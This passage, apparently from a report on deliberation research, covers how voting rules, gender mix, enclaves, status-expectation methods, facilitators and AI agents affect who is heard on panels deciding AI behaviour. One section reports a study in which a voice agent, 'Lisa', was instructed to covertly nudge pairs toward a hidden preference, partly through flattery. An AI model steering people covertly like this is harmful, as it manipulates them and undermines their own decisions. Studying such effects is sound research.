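Each group had to choose the "most just" way to share out income. The options ranged from letting everyone keep their earnings to dividing all the money equally. Members talked for about 25 minutes on average, without a moderator, and voted by secret ballot. Most groups chose an option in between, with a guaranteed minimum. Members then earned money by correcting spelling mistakes, and the group's choice determined what each took home. This task is closer to writing principles for an AI than judging black-and-white panels is, because the question was about values and had no answer key.

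A separate audio track for each member recorded how long they spoke. In a group of five, an equal share is 20 per cent.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

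Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke much less than an equal share of the time, while women in groups of four women and one man spoke slightly more than an equal share. Under unanimity, the average woman's share of the talk stayed between 17 and 18 per cent whatever the gender mix. Men's shares varied far more, and a lone man took 28.9 per cent.

Karpowitz and colleagues conclude that unanimity helps women when they are few and majority rule helps them when they are many. The table supports this mainly in the 35 groups with either one woman or four. With two women, unanimity added only one percentage point to each woman's share, and with three, women spoke slightly more under unanimity, contrary to the prediction. The paper uses one-sided significance tests, which are easier to pass, but its main result, that the effect of adding women depends on the voting rule, would also pass a two-sided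 test.

After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the last column shows roughly what to expect if gender made no difference.

| Women in the group | A woman came first under majority rule | A woman came first under unanimity | Expected if gender made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
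| 1 or 2 | 2 of 16 groups (13%) | 4 of 16 groups (25%) | About 28% |
| 3 or 4 | 11 of 15 groups (73%) | 9 of 17 groups (53%) | About 70% |

The researchers' two favoured settings, unanimity with few women and majority rule with many, both come close to equality. But the difference between 13 and 25 per cent amounts to only two groups. *Why women's numbers elevate women's influence, and when they do not* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Mattioli, 2015), a follow-up article, gives a more striking figure. In the nine majority-rule groups with a lone woman, the women received one vote in total. They would have received about nine if the men had voted at random for anyone but themselves.

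The groups' decisions also shifted, though the evidence for this is weaker. Women tend to favour more help for the poor. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert report in *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* that under majority rule, groups with three or four women set the guaranteed minimum income $3,580 a year higher than groups with one or two. They allowed for the number of liberals in each group, so the difference isn't simply due to more generous people being present. Among groups with few women, those that needed unanimity set the minimum more than $3,700 higher than those that voted by majority. The first difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test, and the second narrowly misses significance.

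### Why the best rule depends on who is outnumbered

Under unanimity, a group can't finish without every member's consent, so the others have a reason to ask a quiet member what she thinks, and she has a reason to tell them. Under majority rule, three people out of five can ignore the other two. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that the rules also set a tone, because unanimity implies that everyone should be included and majority rule implies that the larger side is entitled to win. Unanimity protects outnumbered men in the same way as outnumbered women. In this experiment, the women used that protection to get close to an equal share of the talk, while the men used it to take more than an equal share.

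The pattern of interruptions fits this account. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant's *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* counted supportive interruptions ("good point") and hostile ones ("I disagree", or an abrupt change of subject). In majority-rule groups with few women, more than half of men's interruptions of women were hostile, compared with less than 19 per cent where women were the majority. The paper also found that women who faced hostile interruptions seemed less influential, both to themselves and to others.

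The subjects women raised also differed by decision rule. In majority-rule groups with one or two women, only 13 per cent of the women mentioned children while discussing how to share income, compared with 46 per cent under unanimity. In majority-rule groups with few women, the more the women talked about children, families and the poor relative to pay and taxes, the less generous the group's decision was. The women chose what to talk about, so this doesn't show that raising these subjects caused the less generous decisions, but it is another reason not to treat speaking time as influence.

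American school boards, which vote by majority, show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate from official minutes that women took just over 13 per cent of the speaking turns on boards where they held 20 per cent of the seats, and 40 per cent where they held half. Women reached an equal share of the turns only when they held about 70 per cent of the seats. Boards with many women may differ in other ways, though the estimates adjust for members' experience and education, among other things.

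The result is about gender, and extending it to occupation is an inference. If it does extend, unanimity would be the wrong rule for the six-person call about medical advice, because it would protect the surgeon, who is outnumbered but has the most status. Unanimity would suit a panel of five doctors and one bus driver much better.

The outcome also depends on what happens if the group fails to agree. Suppose the chatbot's existing rule is a 2 on the panel's scale from 0 to 10, and the developer will keep it unless all six members agree on a change. The surgeon wants a 1 and the accountant a 5, while the others want a 7 or an 8. The surgeon has no reason to accept anything above 2, so the other five can't loosen the rule, though they could under majority rule. In the experiment, the organisers did not tell groups what would happen if they failed to agree, so the results provide little evidence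 about this kind of bargaining.

### Where the mix made little difference

*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) gives less reason to worry about the gender mix. The researchers ran 39 moderated text discussions about immigration with constituents of two US senators, on the same platform that Kennedy and colleagues studied. They compared 198 people who took part with others who worked through the same material alone and with a control group that received only information. Discussion raised satisfaction with the session by 10 percentage points over the control group, and working alone raised it by 4. The researchers found little evidence that a person's gender, or the number of women in the group, reduced the benefits of discussion.

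This is more compatible with the 94-group experiment than it seems. Minozzi and colleagues measured satisfaction, knowledge and trust, and someone can enjoy a discussion in which nobody follows their advice. They also warn that their sample was probably too small to estimate such differences precisely. Another 32 people joined a discussion but never completed the survey, and they may have been the ones who disliked it. Still, a moderator was present, nobody could talk over anyone else, and members did not have to agree on one answer. Any of these could weaken the effect of being outnumbered, so an organiser running moderated text sessions has less reason to rearrange groups than one running unmoderated meetings.

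The closest evidence for annotation teams comes from students who worked together for months. Karpowitz, Preece and Stoddard (2020), in *Strength in Numbers*, randomly assigned the gender mix of semester-long teams on an American accounting course. Teammates saw lone women as less influential than women on mostly female teams, even after the researchers allowed for women's smaller share of the group. A semester of seeing one another's work was apparently not enough to stop teammates relying on gender. If the same is true of annotators, a manager with four women and eight men might do better to form two teams with two women each than four teams with one woman each, although this leaves other teams with no women.

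### Does unanimity protect dissenters or wear them down?

People often warn that consensus invites conformity, because someone who disagrees holds everybody up and the easiest way to end the meeting is to give in. Karpowitz and colleagues accept that unanimity may push a minority towards the group's view by the end. In the Phoenix mock juries, which had to be unanimous, jurors of colour changed other people's private preferences but not the verdict.

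The 94 groups provide evidence on the other side. Karpowitz and colleagues compared the principle each woman privately preferred before the discussion with the principles she endorsed aloud. They estimate that when women were outnumbered four to one, they endorsed something other than their first choice nearly six times as often under majority rule as under unanimity. Some of these women may have been persuaded. But in majority-rule groups with few women, the women also ended up less certain of their own preferences, which looks more like lost confidence than persuasion. The voting rule and gender mix had little effect on men's certainty.

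Both findings may be right, because they concern different stages. A unanimity rule can get a reluctant member to speak during the discussion and still put pressure on that member at the end. The secret ballot may also matter. In the 94 groups, a woman could block a decision without the others knowing for certain who did, whereas a juror who holds out usually has to defend the position to eleven impatient people.

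Groups may also be able to have the inclusive discussion without the veto. Karpowitz and colleagues re-examined civic groups in Wisconsin and Illinois that met to talk about race without having to decide anything. Organisers told participants to listen carefully and not to monopolise the conversation. As in the unanimous groups, women's participation was closest to equal in groups with fewer women. This was not an experiment, but it suggests that instructions can produce some of the effects of unanimity.

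An organiser of an AI panel could try the same thing by asking the group to report at least one reason from every member and then collecting private ratings. The group would still have to consult the caretaker about the clinic that is shut at night, but nobody would have to give in for the meeting to end. To test this, organisers could randomly assign panels to majority rule, unanimity, or the reasons-and-ratings format, and record members' private views before and after. If unanimity mainly protects dissenters, its agreed answers should be close to the members' final private ratings. If it mainly wears dissenters down until they agree, its answers should be further from those ratings than the majority-rule answers are.

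Two annotators who must agree on a label are working under a unanimity rule, and neither can disagree anonymously. Their manager could make it easier to hold out by accepting "disputed" as a final label. If three annotators decided by majority, a lone junior would be in much the same position as the lone woman under majority rule. Keeping all three labels would at least preserve the junior's view. No trial appears to have compared these options in annotation teams.

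### Talking separately first

People with less status can also meet among themselves before joining a mixed discussion. This practice, which researchers call enclave deliberation, applies Fraser's suggestion that subordinated groups need arenas of their own. On the six-person call, the caretaker and the carer might find that they both want the chatbot to answer at night. The caretaker would then join the full discussion with an ally and a better-rehearsed argument, and might be less likely to drop the point when the surgeon frowns.

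*Addressing Power Imbalances in Deliberation* (Obuobi, 2025) describes a 2001 Australian Deliberative Poll on reconciliation with Indigenous people. The organisers held regional discussions beforehand to identify possible policies and help write the questions. They also placed additional Indigenous participants in half of the small groups. Indigenous people made up only about 2.5 per cent of the population, so about 78 per cent of randomly filled groups of ten would have had no Indigenous member, and most of the rest would have had just one. The organisers found greater differences in policy positions in the groups with Indigenous members than in those without.

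Adding members of a small minority to some groups leaves fewer for the others. In Meta's 2023 forum, only 11 of the 393 American participants had no more than primary schooling. Organisers could have put all 11 in one group, where graduates would not have outnumbered them, but then no graduate would have heard them. Meeting separately first and then mixing partly avoids this problem, but makes the event longer.

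The best experimental evidence that separate groups help comes from Karpowitz and Mendelberg, in *Do Enclaves Remediate Social Inequality?*. They randomly assigned women to all-female groups and compared them with women in groups that had a few men. Women in the all-female groups did better on most measures, including confidence, influence and the policies they argued for, but only under unanimous rule. Under majority rule, women who outnumbered the men were already doing well, so removing the men added little. Men-only groups did not help men, which suggests that the benefit comes from getting away from higher-status people and not simply from being among similar ones. The study did not move the women into mixed groups afterward, so it doesn't show whether any gain in confidence would last there.

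Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund (2017), in *Talking with like-minded people*, randomly assigned 207 people to discuss immigration either with people who shared their views or in groups with both restrictive and permissive members. Participants with more resources (people better equipped to take part in politics) tended to be more active in both kinds of group, but those with fewer resources felt that the discussion was more equal among like-minded people. An organiser who relied on a satisfaction survey could therefore wrongly conclude that grouping like-minded people together had made participation equal.

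Members of these groups also shared an opinion, not a level of status, so the experiment only indirectly tests having people meet separately by status. Sorting people by their opinion on immigration can put a nurse and a surgeon in the same group and two bus drivers in different ones. It removes the disagreement that makes some people reluctant to speak, but can leave differences in status within each group.

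The main risk of separate meetings is that people leave with more extreme views than they arrived with. *Examining the Quality of Enclave Deliberation*, by Himmelroos and Grönlund, discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that talk among like-minded people may have serious repercussions for what citizens have in common. Members hear many arguments for the view they already hold and few against it, and may want to show loyalty to the group. If the carer, the caretaker, the student and the driver all start at 7 or 8, twenty minutes of discussion could move them to 9 before anybody mentions a drug interaction.

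Good structure seems to reduce this risk. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) report in a Finnish study, *Samtal om svenskan* ("Conversations about Swedish"), that discussion rules combined with moderation counteract polarisation in like-minded groups. For an AI panel, this would mean giving the separate groups the same balanced briefing as everyone else and asking them to prepare questions rather than a joint position. Organisers could also form separate groups whose members differ from each other in other ways. Each member of a 2006 panel on wireless internet in Silicon Valley belonged to at least one disadvantaged group, such as people who were old, disabled or on low incomes. Obuobi writes that this variety prevented groupthink.

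Junior annotators could likewise discuss difficult items among themselves before meeting a senior reviewer. They might discover that several of them had privately doubted the same guideline. But they might also talk each other into a mistake, so the team should save each person's labels before the first discussion. To test whether separate meetings help, a team would need to give other juniors the same amount of preparation in groups that include senior staff. Otherwise any improvement could come from the extra practice.

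### Changing what people expect of one another

Rearranging groups and changing voting rules mostly doesn't change members' beliefs about who is competent. The sociologist Elizabeth Cohen developed ways to change those beliefs directly, for classrooms where the same few children dominated every group exercise. Cohen's methods are part of a teaching programme called *Complex Instruction*, which gives small groups open-ended tasks that pupils can't complete without one another.

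The first method changes how pupils see the task. Before they start, the teacher explains that it needs many different abilities, such as reading, building, drawing and noticing patterns, and that nobody in the group has all of them but everybody has some. A child who reads badly then has a reason to expect to be useful, and the other children have a reason to expect it too. In the second method, the teacher watches for a low-status pupil doing something well, says so in front of the group, and explains why it matters to the task. The praise has to be true and more specific than "Good work, Ana". If the teacher says "Ana has worked out why the bridge keeps falling, and you'll need that for the next step", the others have a reason to ask Ana.

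*Producing Equal-Status Interaction in the Heterogeneous Classroom* (Cohen and Lotan, 1995) tested the two methods in 13 elementary-school classrooms. Where teachers used them more, low-status pupils took part more, while high-status pupils took part about as much as before. This is a better way to narrow the gap in participation than silencing high-status pupils. But teachers who used the methods often may also have been better teachers, and 13 classrooms are too few to rule this out.

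Experiments on adults have tested these ideas separately. Carla Goar and Jane Sell reported in 2005 that racial inequality in participation was smaller in groups that believed their task needed many different abilities. In a 1983 experiment by M. D. Pugh and Ralph Wahrman, telling participants that men and women were equally good at the task did not remove men's advantage in influence, but showing them that the woman had done better made her influence roughly equal to the man's.

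Calculating expectations helps to explain why contradicting a stereotype works better than asking people to ignore it. With the laboratory averages used earlier, the surgeon keeps an initial answer in 67 per cent of disagreements with the bus driver, and the driver does so in 59 per cent. If an organiser announces that occupation is irrelevant, both figures become 63 per cent if both people believe it and stay the same if neither does. The theory's burden-of-proof idea suggests that they are unlikely to believe it, because an assurance alone is weak proof that a status difference is irrelevant. The announcement may even draw attention to a difference nobody had been thinking about.

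Now suppose the organiser instead shows that the driver has an ability the task directly requires. The driver's expectation value gains 0.75 from the ability and still loses 0.18 from the occupation, while the surgeon's stays at 0.18:

driver: 0.75 − 0.18 = 0.57

driver's advantage: 0.57 − 0.18 = 0.39

The driver would now keep an initial answer in about 67 per cent of disagreements and the surgeon in about 59, so the gap reverses. This works even if people still believe that surgeons are clever, because the new information outweighs the old. But the skill has to matter to the task. If it seemed only as loosely connected to the task as occupation, the driver's total would rise only to 0, and the gap would shrink by half.

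On an AI panel, an organiser could begin by listing what writing a good rule on medical advice requires: knowing which drugs are dangerous together and what it is like to need an answer at two in the morning, and spotting how a worried reader might misunderstand a sentence. The surgeon is likely to be best at only the first. If the carer then points out that the draft ignores people who ask on behalf of a relative, the organiser could say that the panel needs to find gaps like this. This is an inference from classroom and laboratory studies, since nobody appears to have tried Cohen's methods on such a panel.

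The same methods can also make a hierarchy steeper. *The theories of status characteristics and expectation states* (Webster and Slattery Walker, 2016) notes that the theory identifies ways to intensify inequality as well as to overcome it. A host who opens the call with "we're lucky to have a surgeon with us today" is publicly crediting competence to the member who least needs more status. An organiser who works for the developer might also unintentionally praise members whose views suit the company. Recording all praise would let someone else check whether it was given for the quality of members' contributions or for their opinions.

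On questions of value, organisers should credit a member's skill rather than endorse her conclusion. Telling the group that the carer notices who has been left out gives the others a reason to listen to her. But telling them that she is right about how much risk an adult may take would replace the surgeon's authority with hers, or in effect with the organiser's.

Annotation teams can more easily use these methods truthfully, because they have records. If control items show that a junior annotator catches sarcasm or regional slang more reliably than anyone else, the team leader can say so before the next discussion of such items. The leader should name the particular skill, since calling the junior "one of our best people" might lead colleagues to defer on everything. A manager could test the effect by announcing the real strengths of some juniors, chosen at random, and comparing how often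 colleagues adopt the labels of juniors who were and weren't credited. On further control items, colleagues should follow a credited junior more often when the junior is right. If they also do so when the junior is wrong, the announcement has created a new kind of deference.

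## Facilitators, speaking queues and AI moderators

Somebody has to notice that the carer spotted a gap in the draft before an organiser can credit her for it. In many groups, noticing such contributions is the job of a facilitator, or moderator, who runs the discussion without taking a side. The facilitator may be a person or software that manages a queue of speakers. In recent trials, AI agents have also joined the conversation and made arguments.

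### What a facilitator can do

On the six-person call about medical advice, a facilitator could start by asking everyone to speak in turn, with the surgeon last, so that the others state their opinions before hearing the surgeon's. Later, the facilitator could ask the caretaker for a view, stop the accountant from talking over the student, or return to a point that the group skipped: "We haven't said what people should do when the clinic is shut." Inviting people to speak gives them airtime, but the group can still ignore their points, which is harder to do when the facilitator restates them.

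An opening round only slightly reduces a dominant speaker's airtime. Suppose the surgeon would normally talk for 40 per cent of an hour. If all six people first take two minutes each and the surgeon then takes 40 per cent of the remaining 48, the surgeon's total is 2 + 0.4 × 48 ≈ 21 minutes, or 35 per cent. The bigger benefit is probably that the group hears five other opinions before open discussion begins, since the first person to argue for an answer tended to have more influence in the early experiments on email.

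There is little controlled evidence on how much human facilitators help. *The Magic Sauce* reports interviews with facilitators on RegulationRoom, an online platform for discussing policy. Interviews can show what facilitators do, but not what effect it has. Perrault and Zhang (2019), in *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation*, studied how moderation affects people's attitudes to the experience, but those attitudes are weak evidence of who was heard. In the forum on the World Trade Center site, men and women took part equally even in groups without a facilitator.

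In the clearest evidence from a randomised design, discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe strongly affected their groups' answers. A facilitator who chooses which skipped points to raise again could have a similar effect without meaning to. To distinguish how facilitators help a discussion from how they steer it, organisers could give some groups a facilitator who only manages turns, give others one who also restates skipped points, and leave the rest without one. They could then compare how often each member's points got a reply and how far private ratings moved towards the facilitator's opinion.

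Being called on in front of everyone may also embarrass a quiet member. *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which private prompts from a software agent worked better than public ones, and people liked them more. On a video call, a facilitator could prompt a quiet member privately by direct message.

### A queue, a clock and a nudge

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which hosts Meta's forums, does much of this work without a human moderator in the room. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that observed the October 2023 forum, and sharing4good's *Online Deliberation Platform* describe how it works:

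| Feature | How it works | What it leaves to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Videos introduce each phase, a recorded voice announces the topic, and members vote on when to move on | A majority can move on before a hesitant member has spoken |
| Queue | Members press a button to speak and wait their turn, though the software allows brief interruptions | Someone who never presses the button never gets a turn |
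| Time limit | Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds | Members can keep rejoining the queue |
| Nudges | The software prompts people who have said little | They can ignore the prompt |
| Incivility | The software flags language that may be offensive, and asks the group to confirm reports of abuse | The group decides what counts as abuse |

The procedure in the last row could be a problem for a low-status member. If one person finds a remark demeaning and the other nine don't, asking the group to confirm the report leaves the decision to the people least likely to have noticed the problem.

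Stanford's *Online Deliberation Platform* describes the software as allowing "equitable participation". Democracy Technologies saw some people keep their cameras off and say nothing despite repeated nudges. Many others didn't realise they could end a turn early, so the group sat in silence until their 45 seconds ran out. A human moderator would presumably have moved on, and might have found out whether the silent members were shy, confused or absent.

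Equal access to a speaking queue does not ensure equal speaking time. Software also moderated the 2021 poll of young Americans that Kim analysed, and men spoke for at least a third longer than other participants. Kim estimates that on the first day men spoke for 34 per cent longer and took 27 per cent more turns, so the gap came mostly from the number of turns. Men's average turn was only about 6 per cent longer that day (1.34 / 1.27 ≈ 1.06), compared with about 16 per cent on the second day.

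Most of the gap therefore came from how often men spoke, which a limit on the length of each turn doesn't change. Organisers could instead let whoever has spoken least go to the front of the queue, or cap each person's total time. Either change would restrain frequent speakers, but neither would make a silent member press the button.

*Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) compared a Japanese Deliberative Poll held on the platform with an earlier in-person poll that had human moderators and covered a very similar topic. The platform did about as well on surveys and other measures. This is encouraging for organisers who can't afford a moderator for every ten people. But the two events involved different participants at different times, and only one was online, so the comparison can't isolate what the moderators contributed.

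### AI agents that join the discussion

A speaking queue manages turns but adds nothing to the discussion of topics such as chatbots or medicine. Researchers have also tried agents that respond to what people write, argue against the majority, or speak on a member's behalf.

For *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* (2023), Hadfi, Okuhara and colleagues recruited 240 educated Afghans to discuss the fall of Kabul by text, in groups of four. The groups were all-female, all-male or mixed, and the researchers added a chatbot to some groups of each kind. It replied to posts with requests, for example asking participants to back up an idea with an argument. All-female groups offered far more ideas with the chatbot than without it.

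The result is much weaker for mixed groups, where gender could act as a status characteristic. The researchers set the chatbot to respond more favourably to women in these groups, and women exchanged more replies with both women and men. But the paper reports no significant rise in women's ideas or arguments compared with mixed groups that had no chatbot. The chatbot seems to have helped women most when no men were present. The groups had no decision to make, so the trial can't show whether anyone's influence changed.

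Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that suggests arguments a group has not raised. In two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, groups of four or five chatted for ten minutes about AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the chat with a prepared list, picked a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it. Groups without the bot raised an average of 14.7 distinct arguments in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second. With a bot labelled "Moderator", the averages were 16.2 and 17.4, or 10 and 13 per cent higher.

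The participants may not have thought of those extra arguments themselves. The bot supplied up to three per discussion, and the count included arguments that people raised in response to it, so replies to the bot could account for the whole increase of about two. The bot's arguments came from a survey of 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society, so a bot like this could raise the caretaker's point about the clinic only if one of the experts had thought of it first.

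Vuk and colleagues also report that the bot did not make participation more balanced, but their measure probably couldn't have detected a change. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average. If four members post 5 comments each, every ratio is 1. If they post 17, 1, 1 and 1, the ratios are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which also average 1. If the analysis compared average ratios, as the paper's description suggests, it would find almost no difference however unequal the groups were. The researchers could use the same data to check for a change in balance by measuring how far each ratio is from 1. They did not measure any group decision.

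Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran the trial closest to a workplace hierarchy, reported in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They randomly assigned 96 Koreans to 24 text-chat groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option, such as promoting a proven candidate, and the junior towards a bold one. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In some groups, the AI only challenged the majority's view, once every eight messages. In the others, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own without the seniors knowing.

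Neither kind of AI changed how many messages people sent. Juniors with the relay typed 709 characters on average, compared with 578 without AI, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. About 80 per cent of all decisions matched the seniors' preference, and the AI left the decisions largely unchanged. The seniors also outnumbered the junior three to one and could have won any vote, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't show deference to rank.

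The relay made juniors feel worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how safe they felt disagreeing at an average of 4.25 without AI, 4.08 with the AI that only argued, and 3.17 with the relay. They also felt less influential with the relay. They were more satisfied with the outcome when the AI only argued than when there was no AI. One senior said of the agent, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The relay had in effect given the junior's point to a speaker with even less standing, and the junior then watched the group dismiss it. Only about a dozen juniors tried each kind of AI, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

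Shen and colleagues tried a proxy that is harder to ignore. Sixteen students in four groups wore headsets that showed a virtual character, Bob, sitting at their table. A member could privately choose a point from a menu, and Bob would raise his hand, wait for a pause and say it without naming the member. Each group did a second task with an anonymous text board instead of Bob. Four of Bob's 13 remarks led to related talk within 20 seconds. The researchers saw nothing comparable after the six posts on the board, which one participant called "pretty easy to overlook".

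Half the students said they had used Bob for something they did not say aloud, compared with 3 of 16 for the board, but the difference could be due to chance. The figure for Bob also looks doubtful, because the logs list only five people as the source of his 13 remarks, and three of the eight students who said they had used him are not among them. The less talkative half of each group supplied only 5 of Bob's 13 remarks, but 5 of the 6 board posts. These numbers are small, and the study did not measure whether Bob's remarks moved any group's answer towards the views of the people who supplied them.

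A proxy may also stop a member from gaining status. One student worried that someone else could take credit for a good idea raised through a proxy. If Bob makes the caretaker's best point, nobody learns to expect more from the caretaker. Using a proxy can still be a first step toward speaking up. One student had Bob raise a point, saw the group take it up, and then joined in aloud.

Bob and the agent in Lee's trial both ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that current ones far surpass. A newer model might choose better moments to speak and reword people's points more faithfully, but seniors who ignored the agent because it wasn't a person might still ignore it.

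### Statements that an AI drafts

The Habermas Machine avoids the problem of who gets a hearing in live discussion by removing the discussion. Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built it, describe the process, which takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Up to five people each write a private opinion on a question, with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
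3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best.
4. The participants rank the selected drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the participants rank those.
6. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

With an AI mediator, nobody can interrupt, frown or run out of time to speak, and participants need not know who else is in the group. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators, a fairly modest margin. Participants' own views also ended up less divided.

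The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. The statements revised after criticism gave the minority more than its share, probably because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. This protects people who hold an unusual opinion, whatever their status. On the six-person call, the surgeon has the most unusual opinion, having opened at 1 when nobody else was below 5. A process that favours minority criticism could therefore give extra weight to the member who already has the most standing. To test whether the system favours high-status members, researchers would need to compare the final statements with the opening opinions of different groups, such as graduates and non-graduates.

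The system also needs to predict everyone's preferences equally well. Tessler and colleagues warn that the model may predict less accurately for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. Suppose three of five people, including the caretaker, prefer draft A to draft B. If the model wrongly predicts that the caretaker prefers B, B wins the predicted vote by 3 to 2. The participants rank only the drafts they see, so they may never be able to choose A. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the model's predictions about them and letting them make corrections. This would be a good remedy for people who are confident enough to contradict the software.

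Whoever writes the drafts also has power over the wording, because members can only rank the drafts they are given. The builders prevented exact duplicates but took no other special steps to make the drafts represent a range of opinions. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, support AI-assisted deliberation but note that AI summaries often under-represent minority viewpoints. A draft can also win by being vague. The surgeon and the carer might both endorse "chatbots should give medical advice responsibly", leaving the developer to decide what "responsibly" means. The system produced informative statements in small groups, but Tessler and colleagues accept that it might produce bland ones in larger groups.

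*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, which is supposed to let people reason for themselves. A list of the reasons on which a group still disagrees may be more useful to an AI developer than a sentence that everyone can accept. Like a survey, the process also gives participants no chance to question each other.

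### When the group defers to the AI

An AI agent can acquire status. Vuk and colleagues found some evidence of this when they varied the title of the bot that added missing arguments. Participants raised more distinct arguments when it was called "Alex (Moderator)" than when it was called "Alex", by 0.17 of a standard deviation in the first experiment and 0.24 in the second. The title may not explain the whole difference, because the moderator's messages were also highlighted in orange. Telling people that the moderator was an AI had no detectable effect.

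In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied how prominent a voice agent called Lisa was on screen. They asked 18 pairs of people who knew each other to make recommendations for a school with Lisa's help. Lisa had instructions to nudge the pair towards a hidden preference on each question. In one version Lisa sat at a virtual table with the pair and could speak up at any time. In another, Lisa waited at the edge until invited, and in a third, each person consulted Lisa in a private room.

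At the table, people challenged Lisa more than they did in private, but they also felt obliged to be polite. They invited Lisa to speak during lulls and asked for a second opinion even when they already agreed, which gave Lisa more chances to push the hidden preference. In the private rooms, people often accepted suggestions that came with praise for their own ideas. One pair had agreed on cultural experiences for a course, but came back from their private rooms talking about trade.

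Participants' ratings of how much Lisa had influenced the final decision did not differ significantly between the three versions. Prominence therefore changed how Lisa could influence people, but the study doesn't establish that it changed how much influence Lisa had. Self-ratings are also a poor measure of influence that people don't notice. The researchers knew Lisa's hidden preferences, so a better test would be to assign those preferences at random and measure how close each pair's recommendation came to them.

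Lisa also tended to side with whichever person had the stronger opinion, because that person's arguments dominated the conversation. Some people noticed this and softened their position so that their partner wouldn't feel outnumbered. Friends may do this more readily than strangers. In a group with a confident surgeon, an agent that echoes whoever has said most could add to the surgeon's influence while appearing independent. The private rooms also let people report only the parts of Lisa's advice that helped their case.

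AI can also influence a group before it meets. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for a text discussion with another person by talking to a chatbot. Those whose chatbot consistently opposed them changed their opinions more during the discussion than those whose chatbot agreed with them or stayed balanced, even though they trusted the chatbot less. An organiser who offers a chatbot with the briefing should therefore record people's opinions before they use it. Otherwise, some of the chatbot's influence will be mistaken for the effect of other members or missed entirely.

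Using AI to moderate may also change who turns up. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 Germans about deliberative events in which either a person or an AI would do a particular task, such as summarising the discussion. Interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower with AI, against an average of 3.95, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower. These drops are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations, and respondents judged only a description of an event. People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no reluctance, while those who saw large risks showed more.

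For a panel on how AI should behave, this is worse than losing the same number of people at random, because the missing members would disproportionately be those most worried about AI. Organisers could let people choose between a group with a human moderator and one with software. That might bring some sceptics back, but it would also tend to separate them from enthusiasts, so the two would not hear each other's reasons.

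## Combining individual answers into a collective preference

Whether a person or software moderates a panel, the organiser needs a rule for combining the individual answers into a collective preference. A good rule can stop a large group from shutting out a small one, and can give more weight to underrepresented kinds of people. But every rule works on the answers people recorded, so it can't undo any deference that influenced those answers.

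### Ballots before and after

On the six-person call about medical advice, the opening marks averaged 6. Suppose three people then change their marks. The student moves from 7 to 5 because the surgeon explains a drug interaction, and the bus driver also moves from 7 to 5, but only because of the surgeon's profession. The caretaker says 4 aloud but privately still thinks 8.

| How the organiser collects the answer | Result | What it includes |
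|---|---|---|
| Private ballot before the discussion | 6.0 | Nothing that anyone learned or gave up on the call |
| Private ballot after the discussion | 5.3 | The student's learning and the driver's deference |
| Show of hands after the discussion | 4.7 | Both of those, and the caretaker's public yielding |
| Consensus statement | Whatever all six will accept | All of the above, and any concessions made to finish on time |

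Keeping what the student learned but removing the driver's deference would give 5.7. No rule can recover that number from the final ballots, because the student and the driver both wrote 5. A private ballot removes the effect of people yielding only in public, but it still gives full weight to a changed mind, whatever the reason for the change. Collecting ballots before and after the discussion at least shows how far it moved people.

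Using the median instead of the mean doesn't solve this. It limits the effect of the surgeon's own extreme mark, since the median would be the same whether the surgeon gave a 1 or a 4. But when the student and the driver shift their marks, the median falls from 7 to 5, while the mean falls by only 0.7. A high-status member who can sway people in the middle therefore affects the median more than the mean.

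Public votes can make people give way, but they can also make deadlock more likely. In Kerr and MacCoun (1985), *The effects of jury size and polling method*, 612 students sat on mock juries in robbery cases. When a case was close, juries of typical size were less likely to deadlock if they polled by secret ballot than by show of hands. Perhaps people who have voted publicly don't like to be seen changing sides. If so, secret polls during a discussion make it easier for people to change their minds, whether their reasons are good or bad.

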